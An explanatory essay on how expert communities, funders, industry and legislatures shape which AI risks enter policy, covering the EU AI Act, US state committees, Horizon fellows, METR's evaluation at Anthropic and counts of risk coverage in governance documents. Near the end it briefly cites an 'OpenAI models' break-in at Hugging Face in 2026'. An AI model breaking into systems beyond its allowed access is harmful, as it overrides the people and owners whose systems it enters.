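California's governor had asked the experts there for advice, whereas hundreds of people volunteered theirs in the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares submissions to that consultation with the text of the AI Act adopted in 2024. Lake sorted the claims in each submission by the kind of belief they expressed, grouped submissions with similar beliefs, and checked which beliefs matched the final law.

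Each group contained a mixture of companies, civil society organisations and public authorities, so the groups did not divide industry from campaigners. The type of claim mattered more. Proposals about oversight, regulatory design or which office should be responsible were more visible in the Act than broad claims about values or Europe's economic strategy. Lake calls this "institutional filtering". EU officials have to write obligations that a company can follow and an authority can enforce, so a request for a human reviewer with the power to overturn a decision is more useful to them than a statement that AI must respect human dignity.

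The explanation is plausible, and Lake claims no more than that. The thesis compares only the beginning and end of the process, so it cannot show when a claim disappeared or who removed it. The finding may also have a simpler explanation. The Commission was consulting on its own white paper, which already treated AI partly as a source of risk that needed regulation, so submissions that suggested ways of regulating risk would have resembled the Act even if officials had never read them. Either way, the finding is evidence against simple capture by industry, because a company with a vague request also did badly. But companies and well-funded groups can afford lawyers who turn a grievance into a draft clause, so a preference for precise claims will tend to favour them.

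American state governments seem to narrow the range of AI risks they consider before anyone drafts a law. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the committees that states have set up to advise on AI policy. They ran up to 64 searches for each of the 50 states and found committees in 31, of which 18 had published a report. They coded each report's reasons for taking an interest in AI and the benefits and risks it described, and compared the risks with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from academic research.

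The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks across economic sectors. Their discussions of risk were often brief and vague, and only partly matched the academic catalogue. Researchers tend to describe risks as "socio-technical", meaning they arise from a system together with the people and institutions around it. Benefits software, for example, does more damage in an office where staff are afraid to overrule it. The committees mostly treated each risk in isolation, as if it came from the software alone.

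As Migineishvili and colleagues admit, the researchers' view is not an ideal standard for comparison either. A committee that must advise on schools, farms and hospitals in one report may have good reasons to be brief. The study also does not show what the legislatures did with the reports. Still, the demands of legal drafting are unlikely to explain omissions in documents that impose no duties. The claims that reach Lake's filter may already have passed an earlier, less visible selection.

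### Military uses

Some uses of AI never reach risk assessment because lawmakers have excluded them from the law. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts any system that its maker sells, or its user runs, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act will therefore impose duties on a shop that uses a program to pick cashiers but not on an army that uses one to pick targets. The exemption covers only those purposes, so if the supplier also sells the army's program to the police, the Act applies to police use of it.

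The AI Act exempts military and national security systems mostly for a constitutional reason, which is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's introductory paragraphs also describe international law as the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The Commission's first draft in 2021 exempted only military systems, and the national governments then had the exemption widened to cover national security.

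AI experts had also left out military systems, for their own reasons. The International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 specialists under Yoshua Bengio, does not cover lethal autonomous weapons. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes the omission and adds that such weapons are typically narrow systems built for one purpose, whereas the report is about general-purpose models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A legislator relying on the report would have found nothing in it to suggest that this exception mattered.

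The laws of war still apply to armies that use AI. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it, which is a kind of risk assessment. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

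## Who supplies the experts and who pays them

Experts usually learn what counts as a serious AI risk from the forums they read, the programmes that train them and the colleagues who judge their work, long before any government asks for their advice. A few philanthropists and a few companies fund much of this. Experts who go to work in a legislature can therefore bring a particular framing of AI risk with them, even if nobody lobbies for it.

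### How the AI safety community grew

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that the AI safety community grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. According to the summary published by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, members build the community and spread its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

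Forums and career advice bring people into AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. LessWrong is one of the main forums. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who want to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, must win existing members' trust, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. Many beginners also apply to MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced researchers. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years.

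Forecasters estimate when machines might match human abilities or how likely a catastrophe is, and officials can put these numbers in briefings. Forecasts also affect how researchers work, because someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see little point in spending a year on a journal article.

Research papers in this field circulate fast and often skip peer review. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." With a prize, the funder chooses the question and the judges, and people who have never applied for a grant may spend months on an entry. Much of the field's money came suddenly in 2022, from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund dissolved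 when his company went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues noticed that AI safety researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation. This makes collaboration quick but gives outsiders, such as legislators, little to check. Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in the same depth, so they cannot show that AI safety researchers are more closed than economists or AI ethicists.

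Some critics object to the community's origins, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects its founding ideas to the history of eugenics. But the origin of an idea does not show whether it is true, and a biologist unfamiliar with those ideas may have good reasons to worry about AI and pathogens. The paper is more persuasive on the companies' safety frameworks, which company staff design without consulting the public. NVIDIA's framework is unusual because it covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee.

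The largest philanthropic funder is probably Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By Transformer's count, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of highly capable AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

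Grant-makers also favour some research methods over others. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that grant schemes from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute mainly supported technical work on making models follow human intentions. Until very recently, the large AI companies' own research also focused much more on what models can do than on how people use them. An engineer with a test for weapons knowledge would have found funding more easily than a psychologist planning a two-year study of lonely teenagers.

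### Fellows in government

Few people in the United States Congress specialise in AI. In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI, though one was advertising such a post (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Outside organisations help to fill the gap under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or the federal government.

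The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million, runs the most controversial fellowship scheme. A 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more than a dozen of its AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was then working on AI legislation with three other senators, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

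Open Philanthropy had also given about $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and more than $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, testified to a Senate panel that September about the dangers of AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress might deal with AI only once, and that if it focused on distant catastrophes it would neglect the systems already in use.

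Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or select them for their views on catastrophic risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, nine fellows had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones. Some of the fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

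Even a selection process that ignores opinions can produce a group that leans one way. Suppose 1,000 graduates want to work on AI policy, and half of them worry mainly about catastrophe. These 500 have had career advice, training and a paid year of research, so 200 of them apply for a fellowship. Only 50 of the other 500 apply, because few of them have heard of it. If the organisers choose 20 fellows without regard to opinion, they will choose, on average, 16 from the first group and four from the second. Horizon's critics and defenders could therefore both be right about how it selects people.

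Fellows may have influence long after the fellowship ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026) shows that Horizon was recruiting again in the summer of 2026. Other schemes now do similar work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows who will work on topics such as how the government evaluates advanced models and how to strengthen protection against biological threats.

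It is much harder to show what the fellows changed. In May 2024, Schumer and the three senators with Horizon fellows published a plan for AI policy. Most headlines were about its support for innovation, but it also had a section on guarding against AI risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took that section as a sign of the community's influence, though the senators might have included it anyway. A fellow who writes a briefing has some control over which risks a senator hears about, but the senator also hears from donors, colleagues and voters.

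### Do AI experts form one community?

Peter Haas thought expert communities were persuasive partly because their members agreed on causes, evidence and policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied this theory to researchers, engineers and campaigners working on AI, treating them as a single community. This community had won some victories. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter against weapons that choose and kill targets on their own. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google decided not to renew it.

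Belfield used five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross to ask whether such successes would continue. Experts have more influence when an issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, when the subject is technical and has respected data, when they act early, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers met all five conditions at the time, but was least sure that they would stay united, especially over military work. Researchers had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda but had not won a ban.

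Six years later, Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division between safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

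Roytburg and Miller's figures imply that of every 100 links between co-authors, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each. If people had picked co-authors without regard to camp, about half the links would have joined one of each. The separation is therefore real, but it is less sharp than these figures imply, because roughly half of the 4,564 authors in the map used vocabulary from both camps in their papers. The published percentages fit together only if every author counts as safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned these people to one side or left them out.

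Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is weaker. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people would connect any two groups in this network, so the finding reveals little about safety and ethics.

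Safety and ethics researchers look like two communities by Haas's criteria, notably because they collect different evidence. Safety researchers attack a model to see what they can make it do, while ethics researchers audit its effects on people.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warned that such a division would reduce both sides' influence, because policymakers might come to see them as competing interest groups. They cited as a model the arms controllers behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, who agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with American officials and Soviet scientists. They used nanotechnology as a cautionary case, because a public quarrel between two of its leading figures in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. In a 2019 article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas had argued that organised expert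 communities can help bring about arms control, though AI and nuclear weapons differ in important ways.

Stix and Maas proposed getting around the division with an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement between people who support the same rule for different reasons. A safety researcher might want companies to report accidents because small failures are early signs of large ones, and an ethics researcher might want it because victims need evidence. They can campaign together without settling which reason is better.

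The arms controllers Emanuel Adler described were a collection of factions that put off the question of abolition, so they fit this proposal better than the idea of a united community. An AI coalition built this way would probably also put off its most divisive questions, including whether companies should build some systems at all.

The arms controllers advised the American government, which owned the weapons and could sign the treaty. But the AI models that worry experts most belong to companies, which also employ many of the experts. Belfield attributed much of the leverage Google's staff had in 2018 to the shortage of people with their skills. Such employees can refuse a contract, but they also have high salaries and company shares to lose.

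### Industry as a source of experts and ideas

AI companies' money and access are another possible explanation for how risks get defined. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about industry influence in the United States. They counted this influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public interest. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

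The experts said that companies hold workshops for officials on which harms matter most, warn that regulation would help China win a race, and promote their own safety policies as the obvious basis for a law. Companies may also argue that, because a model has many uses, its police or military applications are somebody else's responsibility. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Carol Cohn had found much the same problem among nuclear analysts, who would listen only to people who used their terms.

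These numbers do not measure how much influence companies have. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so they may have named some they would not have thought of unprompted. Most did not believe that American policy had already been captured. The experts were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules that kept out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. Critics of Open Philanthropy instead feared that a licensing law would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals.

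The study also did not cover other interest groups, including philanthropic ones. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, which had received the Open Philanthropy grants the year before. This is no reason to doubt the interviews, but it illustrates how hard it is to find an AI policy researcher with no connection to any of the main funders. The ethics community has the same difficulty. At its leading conference, one interviewee asked a group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

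Philanthropic and company money also mix. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, though he promised to give any profit to charity. People connected to the two sources of money did not always want the same laws. In 2023 Alstott shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staffers, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". They agreed more about which dangers were serious than about what companies should have to do. Lobbying and expert judgement were similarly hard to separate over the EU's code of practice.

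### International panels

Governments have tried to get more balanced advice by appointing international bodies. Those at the British summit of November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provided the staff. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. Governments limited the report to general-purpose AI but left the content to Bengio's writers, who do not recommend policies.

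Roytburg and Miller's complaint that the report largely neglects bias and fairness is too harsh on the first full edition, of January 2025, which had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the market in a few companies. It is fairer to the February 2026 edition, which concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped those sections. The new edition kept weapons, hacking and loss of control, and added a section on human autonomy that considers people's emotional dependence on chatbots, which can harm lonely teenagers. It no longer had a section on bias, which can harm job applicants, although nobody had shown in the meantime that discrimination had become less common.

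The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers a wider subject and chooses its members more formally. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed its 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them the following February over the objections of the United States. No more than two may come from the same country or institution, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. Their reports must inform policy without prescribing it.

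The nationality limits keep one country from dominating the UN panel, but they do not affect where members trained or who funds their research. The governments in the General Assembly, which wanted the panel's advice, also confined it to non-military uses of AI. The International AI Safety Report does not cover lethal autonomous weapons, so a legislator who wants an international assessment of how armies choose targets with AI will not find one from either source.

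Dividing the work between the two bodies would make sense if the UN panel covered the subjects the other report has dropped. But a minister with time for only one report may well pick the one with the shorter list of dramatic risks.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since 2026 some experts have worked inside an AI company without being its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have much the same access as employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported for the French technology site Clubic that there are six of them and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company. It also wants them to know how to assess advanced models' capabilities, which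 favours people from the AI safety community.

The first results came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the acceleration came from AI itself.

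In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's access to the private version was useful because no outsider could have made that correction from the public version alone.

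Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding material that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

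Matias, who studies technology and society, has compared today's AI experts with the Cold War advisers in Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability*. According to Wilson, some of those advisers held contracts with weapons makers. Matias does not discuss evaluators inside AI laboratories, but the comparison also applies to them.

| | Cold War science advisers | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The government, through security clearance | The company, by agreement |
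| Who pays | The government, universities and sometimes contractors | METR's own funders, with free use of models from Anthropic |
| Who hears the advice | Mainly officials | Anthropic and the public |
| Who can withhold it | The government, by classifying it | Anthropic, by redacting it, though METR may say so |

METR has an advantage over the Cold War advisers because it can say what it left out of its public report, while secrecy often prevented them from doing so. But Cold War officials with clearance could read the classified evidence and change the policy. A legislator who reads METR's report sees the conclusion without most of the evidence, so a law based on it would rest largely on trust.

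The choice of evaluators also affects which risks they examine. METR studies what models can do by themselves, and another of Anthropic's evaluators, SecureBio, specialises in biological threats. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture, and said it was in early talks with the AI platform Hugging Face and others. None of the four is known chiefly for work on discrimination or children. A psychologist with the same access might look for records of what happens when teenagers talk to a chatbot for months. Hardly anyone outside the companies has that information.

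Experts who take no money from a company may still have a similar outlook. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from the organisations that fund and recruit for effective altruism, as Transformer notes. Such people understand the models well enough to find errors, but they are also likely to share the company's view of which errors matter, much as the engineers who calculated blast damage shared the planners' lack of interest in fire.

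Matias's parallel has limits. Barton Bernstein disputes much of Wilson's evidence about contracts, and Matias offers no comparable evidence about individual AI researchers. The argument that rarely used weapons gave forecasters unusual influence applies to an AI catastrophe but not to most uses of AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and researchers could study the results if companies shared the data. Matias also acknowledges a stake in the argument, as an independent researcher who thinks society should pay for more independent research.

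Matias wants people who test AI to have secure jobs in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms, like the jobs that exist for testing medicines and cars. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding and more technical staff in government. Public money would reduce the companies' influence over the evidence, but it would bring its own pressures, as the Cold War advisers' silence on moral questions suggests.

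## How much regulation the experts' framing explains

If the AI safety community decided which AI risks governments took up, official documents would mostly discuss loss of control over AI and its use to make weapons or launch cyberattacks. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, executive orders, agency guidance and standards run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), allows a rough check. Researchers at MIT have compared about 1,000 of its documents with a list of 24 risks. Open Philanthropy has funded CSET, so a bias against safety concerns seems unlikely.

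### What a thousand documents cover

In the MIT team's pilot, according to CSET, five language models and six people rated the same six documents, and the team then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the rest. For each risk, the model now scores a document as having no coverage, a brief mention or good coverage. Good coverage requires clear measures and usually a paragraph or more. Six documents is a small test, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still validating the method in 2026. The team has also found that the model overrates documents that use general governance language.

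The documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that these patterns do not represent the world, because most of the documents are American and most of those are federal. Many of the documents also have no legal force. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that of the documents the model classed as binding law, 44 per cent were in force, 43 per cent were defunct and 12 per cent were still proposals. The counts therefore measure official attention, which is only loosely related to what companies have to do.

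*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing countries by covering only the 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 | 38% | 71 |
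| Races between developers or countries | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Models with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |

The figure for weapons may be wrong because an appendix swaps the definitions of weapons and fraud. The true count could be 160, the number listed for fraud. With either number, weapons got more attention than discrimination, as one would expect if safety experts had some influence. But loss of control, the most distinctive worry of the AI safety community, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination, and neither ranks near the top.

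### What would happen without framing

The table would probably be uneven even if framing had no effect, because attention would still depend on other factors, such as how much damage a risk can do, which laws and agencies already exist to deal with it, or which bills reach a vote.

The nearest thing to a measure of damage is a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, who judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. Hung and colleagues used the same experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. They rescaled each rating from 1–5 to 0–1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. If the experts rate finance at 5 and 30 per cent of the documents mention it, the gap is 1 minus 0.3, or 0.7. Most gaps are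 positive because documents aren't expected to mention every sector, so only the ranking of sectors means much.

Finance has the widest gap between how vulnerable the experts rated a sector and how often the documents mention it. Its median vulnerability rating was the maximum for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it. Public administration has one of the narrowest gaps. More than half the documents in every group mention it, although the experts thought it less vulnerable than other sectors to most risks.

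This mismatch is mild evidence against expert influence, not proof that framing has distorted policy. The ratings are themselves expert opinions, so officials who followed experts like these would have produced a closer match. The evidence is only mild because AGORA leaves out general laws that never mention AI, many of which apply to banks and hospitals.

The second explanation, existing laws and agencies, fits better. Governments have had privacy and computer security officials for decades, and these officials can add AI to their work without a new theory of what is wrong. No office in Washington handles the devaluation of human effort, which 16 documents mention and none covers in detail.

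Congress's calendar also affects which AI risks get into law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual defence bills. A senator who wants an AI provision to become law has a good reason to attach it to one of these bills and frame it as a matter of military security. Accordingly, security was the most common risk among the 147 provisions. Most of the provisions order studies, fund research or bring people together, and very few put requirements on AI systems.

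A different set of documents gives different results. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 prominent AI policies. Alignment and control risks had the highest average score, 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, 0.30. The post's author chose from policies and risks that the safety community follows, which probably raised the alignment and control score. The two counts are still compatible. Safety experts seem to have shaped a few documents written specifically for advanced models, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and to have had little effect on the hundreds of others.

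### An experiment on state legislators

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tests whether legislators behave differently after hearing a different description of AI, which counting documents cannot show. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators about AI, randomly assigning each legislator one of six messages. Each message stressed either technological competition or ethics, and it either gave expert information with fact sheets, told a story, or, for the control group, only described the think tank. One story was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition.

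The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar. The journal paper *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the control messages. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control message, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story. The paper treats the two as equally effective. The ethical messages also did as well as the economic ones in both parties.

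So even on a subject as technical as AI, expert information had no advantage over a story about a man who was wrongly jailed. But the experiment measures only the first step in agenda-setting. A click doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and a staff member may have made it. Every message also came from an expert organisation, which may have made the stories more credible. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, and so did those in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The second result fits Peter Haas's idea that officials turn to experts when they are uncertain, though legislators in those states responded just as much to stories.

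### How AI became partisan

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states, fewer than 2 per cent of those invited, and traces four state laws from 2019 to 2022. At the time, most respondents in both parties considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans). They disagreed about remedies, with two-thirds of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

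Groups with a commercial interest can use a frame, as the bail industry did with bias in Idaho's 2019 law. Courts had begun to use software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Reformers hoped it would replace cash bail, so the bail industry stood to lose its business. Jeff Clayton, who ran the industry's trade association, helped draft a bill requiring proof that such software was free of bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers opposed the bill, although the lawyers might have seemed natural supporters. The representative thought the existing bail system was the real injustice and called bias in software a "theoretical potential problem".

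When some legislators doubted that the software was biased, the bill's supporters began to talk about secrecy instead. Clayton complained of "black box technology" and said transparency was the most important part. The legislature removed the requirement to prove the absence of bias, kept the requirement to make the software's documents public, and passed the bill unanimously. The new framing had publicly changed the content of the law within a few weeks. AI ethics researchers had made the arguments about bias and black boxes familiar, but a trade association used them for its own purposes and dropped the bias argument because it was losing votes.

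Experts seem to have mattered more in Colorado. In 2021 its legislature debated a bill against racial discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition in schools and by the police won some Republican votes. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. The academics may have reassured Republicans, but the second bill also regulated the state rather than private business, and the police disagreed among themselves about it.

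Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". An advocate looks for the policy area where a new issue will meet least resistance, much as Baumgartner and Jones's advocates look for a friendly committee or court. A facial recognition bill that covers schools as well as police departments does not look like an ordinary fight about crime. Subsystem shopping works best while an issue is vague. Once legislators had linked AI to race, business regulation and the size of government, they split along party lines. The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they may have missed bills that would have passed under a different frame.

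### Where the safety frame lost

The AI safety community's greatest successes came in 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Britain held its AI Safety Summit, but they did not last. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, illustrates this with the next large summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025 as the "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and the British government complained that it did not cover national security enough.

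Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

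These changes hurt the AI ethics community more than the AI safety community. "Safety" had been broad enough to include bias, as it did in Biden's order, but "security" was not. The subjects that survived in London and Washington were mostly the ones safety researchers had put first, so those researchers could reasonably regard the loss of the word as minor. Researchers who study discrimination lost a government laboratory that might have worked on it.

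Daniel Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025) compares the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish finds that the safety community failed to win lasting influence in either country, although it had many of the features of an epistemic community, and blames competition between great powers. In the United States, political divisions and pressure for deregulation undid the community's early gains. In China, officials adopted ethical principles and gave experts a formal role, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

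The stronger half of Kalish's argument concerns China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists began to raise safety concerns in the late 2010s. Safety became a respectable subject for policy when prominent Chinese figures attended the British summit and signed an American statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The scientists and their allies then set up the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions abroad, but the state always treated safety as less important than growth.

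Rivalry explains the American case less well. The United States was already competing hard with China when Biden signed the order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, so the change of government explains the timing better. Rivalry can also help safety experts. As Wang points out, limits on exporting advanced chips to China are mainly about competition, but they also restrict who can train the most capable models. Safety experts tended to get their way when their aims matched those of national security officials, but not when they asked the government to restrain its own country.

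Another explanation is that officials only appear to share a frame. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words in policy documents from 2023 to 2025 appeared within 15 words of each other more often than expected by chance. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in EU documents, "robustness" in American ones, and "stability" in Chinese ones, where the word *anquan* means both safety and security. On this view, each government turns an imported idea into something its officials already know how to manage, such as product certification in the EU.

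The finding suggests why a phrase can spread without the experts' policy. The paper's expectation that American policy would follow a market logic is less well supported. "Right" and "privacy" were among the most connected terms in the American documents, and "right" scored higher there than in the EU documents. One of the American documents, Biden's order, was revoked before the period ended, though a deeply rooted national habit should not change with an election.

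The safety community may also have caused some of its own losses. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that advocates had used their influence too early, on laws against dangers that had not yet appeared. They had cited the threat of AI-made pathogens to make the risk vivid. When studies suggested that current models added little to that threat, officials trusted the next warning less. Such laws also create paperwork immediately, while their benefits are invisible if they work. Leicht concluded that advocates should have concentrated on building government institutes, which attracted less opposition.

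Events have only partly supported Leicht's advice. The two governments renamed the institutes within about six months, but both institutes continued to test models, and the states later passed the kind of law that Leicht thought premature. The fears also look less speculative after the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, so the early warnings may have been right even if they damaged the reputations of the people who gave them.

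### Rules that victims put on the agenda

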